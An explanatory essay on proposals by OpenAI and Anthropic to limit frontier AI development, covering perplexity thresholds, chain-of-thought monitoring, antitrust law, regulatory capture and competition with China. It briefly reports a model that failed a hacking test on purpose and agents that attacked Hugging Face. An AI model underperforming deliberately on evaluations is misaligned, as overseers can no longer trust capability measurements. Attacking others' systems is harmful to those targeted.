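OpenAI would rely mainly on perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a huge body of text, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in general.

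A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a text it did not see in training, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, and a lower value means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss.

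The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores that OpenAI disclosed and the abilities that appeared at each level. The table converts the scores into perplexities and typical (geometric mean) probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
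| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Pachocki expects new abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI likewise holds that the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor a model. Pachocki warned that AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, probably faster than monitoring could improve.

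A limit on perplexity has two advantages over a limit on computing power. Better training methods gradually weaken a compute limit, but a perplexity limit would still apply to a model that reached it with less compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to compute for roughly this reason. Perplexity would probably also be harder for a model to fake. Corvane's model failed a hacking test on purpose, but pre-training directly rewards a model for predicting well, which leaves it little room to underperform deliberately.

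### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki admits four problems with his measure. Each matters more if the measure is used to set a binding limit than if it is used to chart progress.

Scores are hard to compare between companies because each company trains and tests its models on different texts and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they look better at prediction than they are. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.65, and only the second appears to cross a limit of 0.70. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove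 this distortion, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use.

Perplexity also misses improvements made after pre-training. A model can do far more when it reasons step by step, but its perplexity does not fall. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit and keep making its model more dangerous through reinforcement learning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show how much trouble reinforcement learning can cause. OpenAI presumably means to address this with the "other evaluations" it wants to use alongside perplexity, but it has not chosen them.

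Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger gains in ability, so a slight error in setting the limit could matter a great deal. Perplexity is also an odd measure for limits meant to be relative to human ability, because nobody can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 whether a model exceeds a human scientist, or by how much.

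Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its own internal code, as InfoCom reported. A company close to a limit would have a reason to do badly on the benchmark, contrary to the usual incentive. Embedded evaluators could run the test, but OpenAI's proposal would then depend on Amodei's.

The larger omissions are political. OpenAI does not set a number for the first threshold, give a date, or name a body that would enforce it. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted after Pachocki's essay that he had not said who would verify that developers had reached the safety milestone. Still, OpenAI made a concession by publishing the scores, because they gave rivals a clearer view of its progress.

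### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, but if several agree to hold back better products, they resemble a cartel restricting output, and good intentions may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

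Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption to start reassuring the public. Both are right, because they are talking about different measures. Each company can write safety cases and hire auditors on its own, and courts are usually more lenient towards joint safety standards than towards joint limits on output. A shared promise not to train beyond a certain perplexity is much riskier legally.

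A law setting the limits would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The antitrust problem is therefore a good reason to involve the government, but it does little to justify a company doing nothing.

### Regulatory capture, and the president

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favour an established company over its rivals. Amodei mentioned the accusation in his September essay and plainly resents it. The accusation deserves an answer regardless of motive, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford auditors more easily than a new one can.

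The details of Amodei's proposal count against the charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a wait for markedly stronger models would delay the leaders most. He also wants to keep companies liable for the harm they do and let states pass stricter laws. The charge fits OpenAI's proposal better. A ceiling on capability would give newcomers time to catch up, but it would also prevent anyone from overtaking the companies that had already reached it.

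Trump has been a more serious obstacle than Sacks's argument, although by November he no longer objected to guardrails in principle. That makes a law more plausible, but he has not endorsed a slower pace, and the accord he signed suggests that by guardrails he means limits that companies set for themselves.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, and could set this up quickly. The Fable 5 order is some evidence that officials can act quickly when they want to. But its legal basis was weak and it did not stop any training, so a clear statute would be much safer than another improvised letter.

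Nvidia, the main supplier of chips, has a commercial reason to object to the pacing its customers propose, because developers that train fewer large models may buy fewer chips. Amodei also supports the three export bills before Congress, which could further reduce Nvidia's sales to China. These commercial interests do not make Nvidia's objections wrong. Huang signed the White House accord, which did not require him to accept a slower pace or tighter export controls.

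### Developers outside the agreement

Amodei opposes a full pause mainly because an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody, which would show how much of his opposition depends on China. Amodei's answer is not obvious, because he also objects that stopping would delay great benefits, and he believes that developers can build AI safely.

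Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The example of the 90-day wait gives a rough idea of how quickly such precautions could erode that lead. If each cycle took 142.5 days instead of 120, American developers would work at 84% of their former speed. A Chinese developer that was nine months behind and kept up its present pace would then need nearly five years to catch up. If the delay were 45 days per cycle instead of 22.5, it would need a little under three.

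That is plenty of time to negotiate, but the estimate assumes that progress stays gradual. If a rival obtained a model that could build its successor in 30 days, it could complete three generations while an American company that observed the wait completed one. Amodei's rule is therefore easiest to follow now, when it slows developers least, but a company would find it hardest to follow alone in the situation he designed it for.

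Amodei's third step, an agreement with authoritarian governments, would fill this gap, but so far the United States and China have agreed only to talk. A law could at least cover the American developers that did not sign the accord.

### What had changed by December 2026

Companies had carried out the embedded evaluator part of the plan more fully than any other. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, and METR published its finding about the speed of Anthropic's research within weeks. The finding is useful for understanding recursive self-improvement, and the public would probably not have had independent information about this otherwise. OpenAI has made the same commitment.

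Mowshowitz says neither company has fully kept its word. He reports that evaluators have useful access, but less than an employee has, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Their concern is understandable, since METR's staff may also visit their competitors. But bank supervisors deal with similarly sensitive information, and their legal right to see it puts them in a much stronger position than evaluators, whom a company can ask to leave.

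The promise to hire auditors in the White House accord is harder to judge, because several signatories had until the end of the year to do so and the deadline had not passed in early December. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set common standards. Those standards will matter more than the number of auditors, because auditors who check a company against its own rules cannot show that the rules are strict enough.

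Anthropic and OpenAI had also taken steps on their own, which each could reverse at any time. Besides its 14-day wait and the six-week delay to its next model, Anthropic had postponed full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters. OpenAI was writing safety cases before its larger training runs and had published its perplexity scores.

Amodei's principles were still an outline that neither put a number on "markedly more capable" nor named an agency to enforce them. The bills he supports in Congress concern exports to China. Some members have pushed for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but no federal law yet limits the pace of domestic AI development. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic plans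 to begin pre-training its next frontier model in January, and Congress is very unlikely to have passed a law limiting the pace of development by then.
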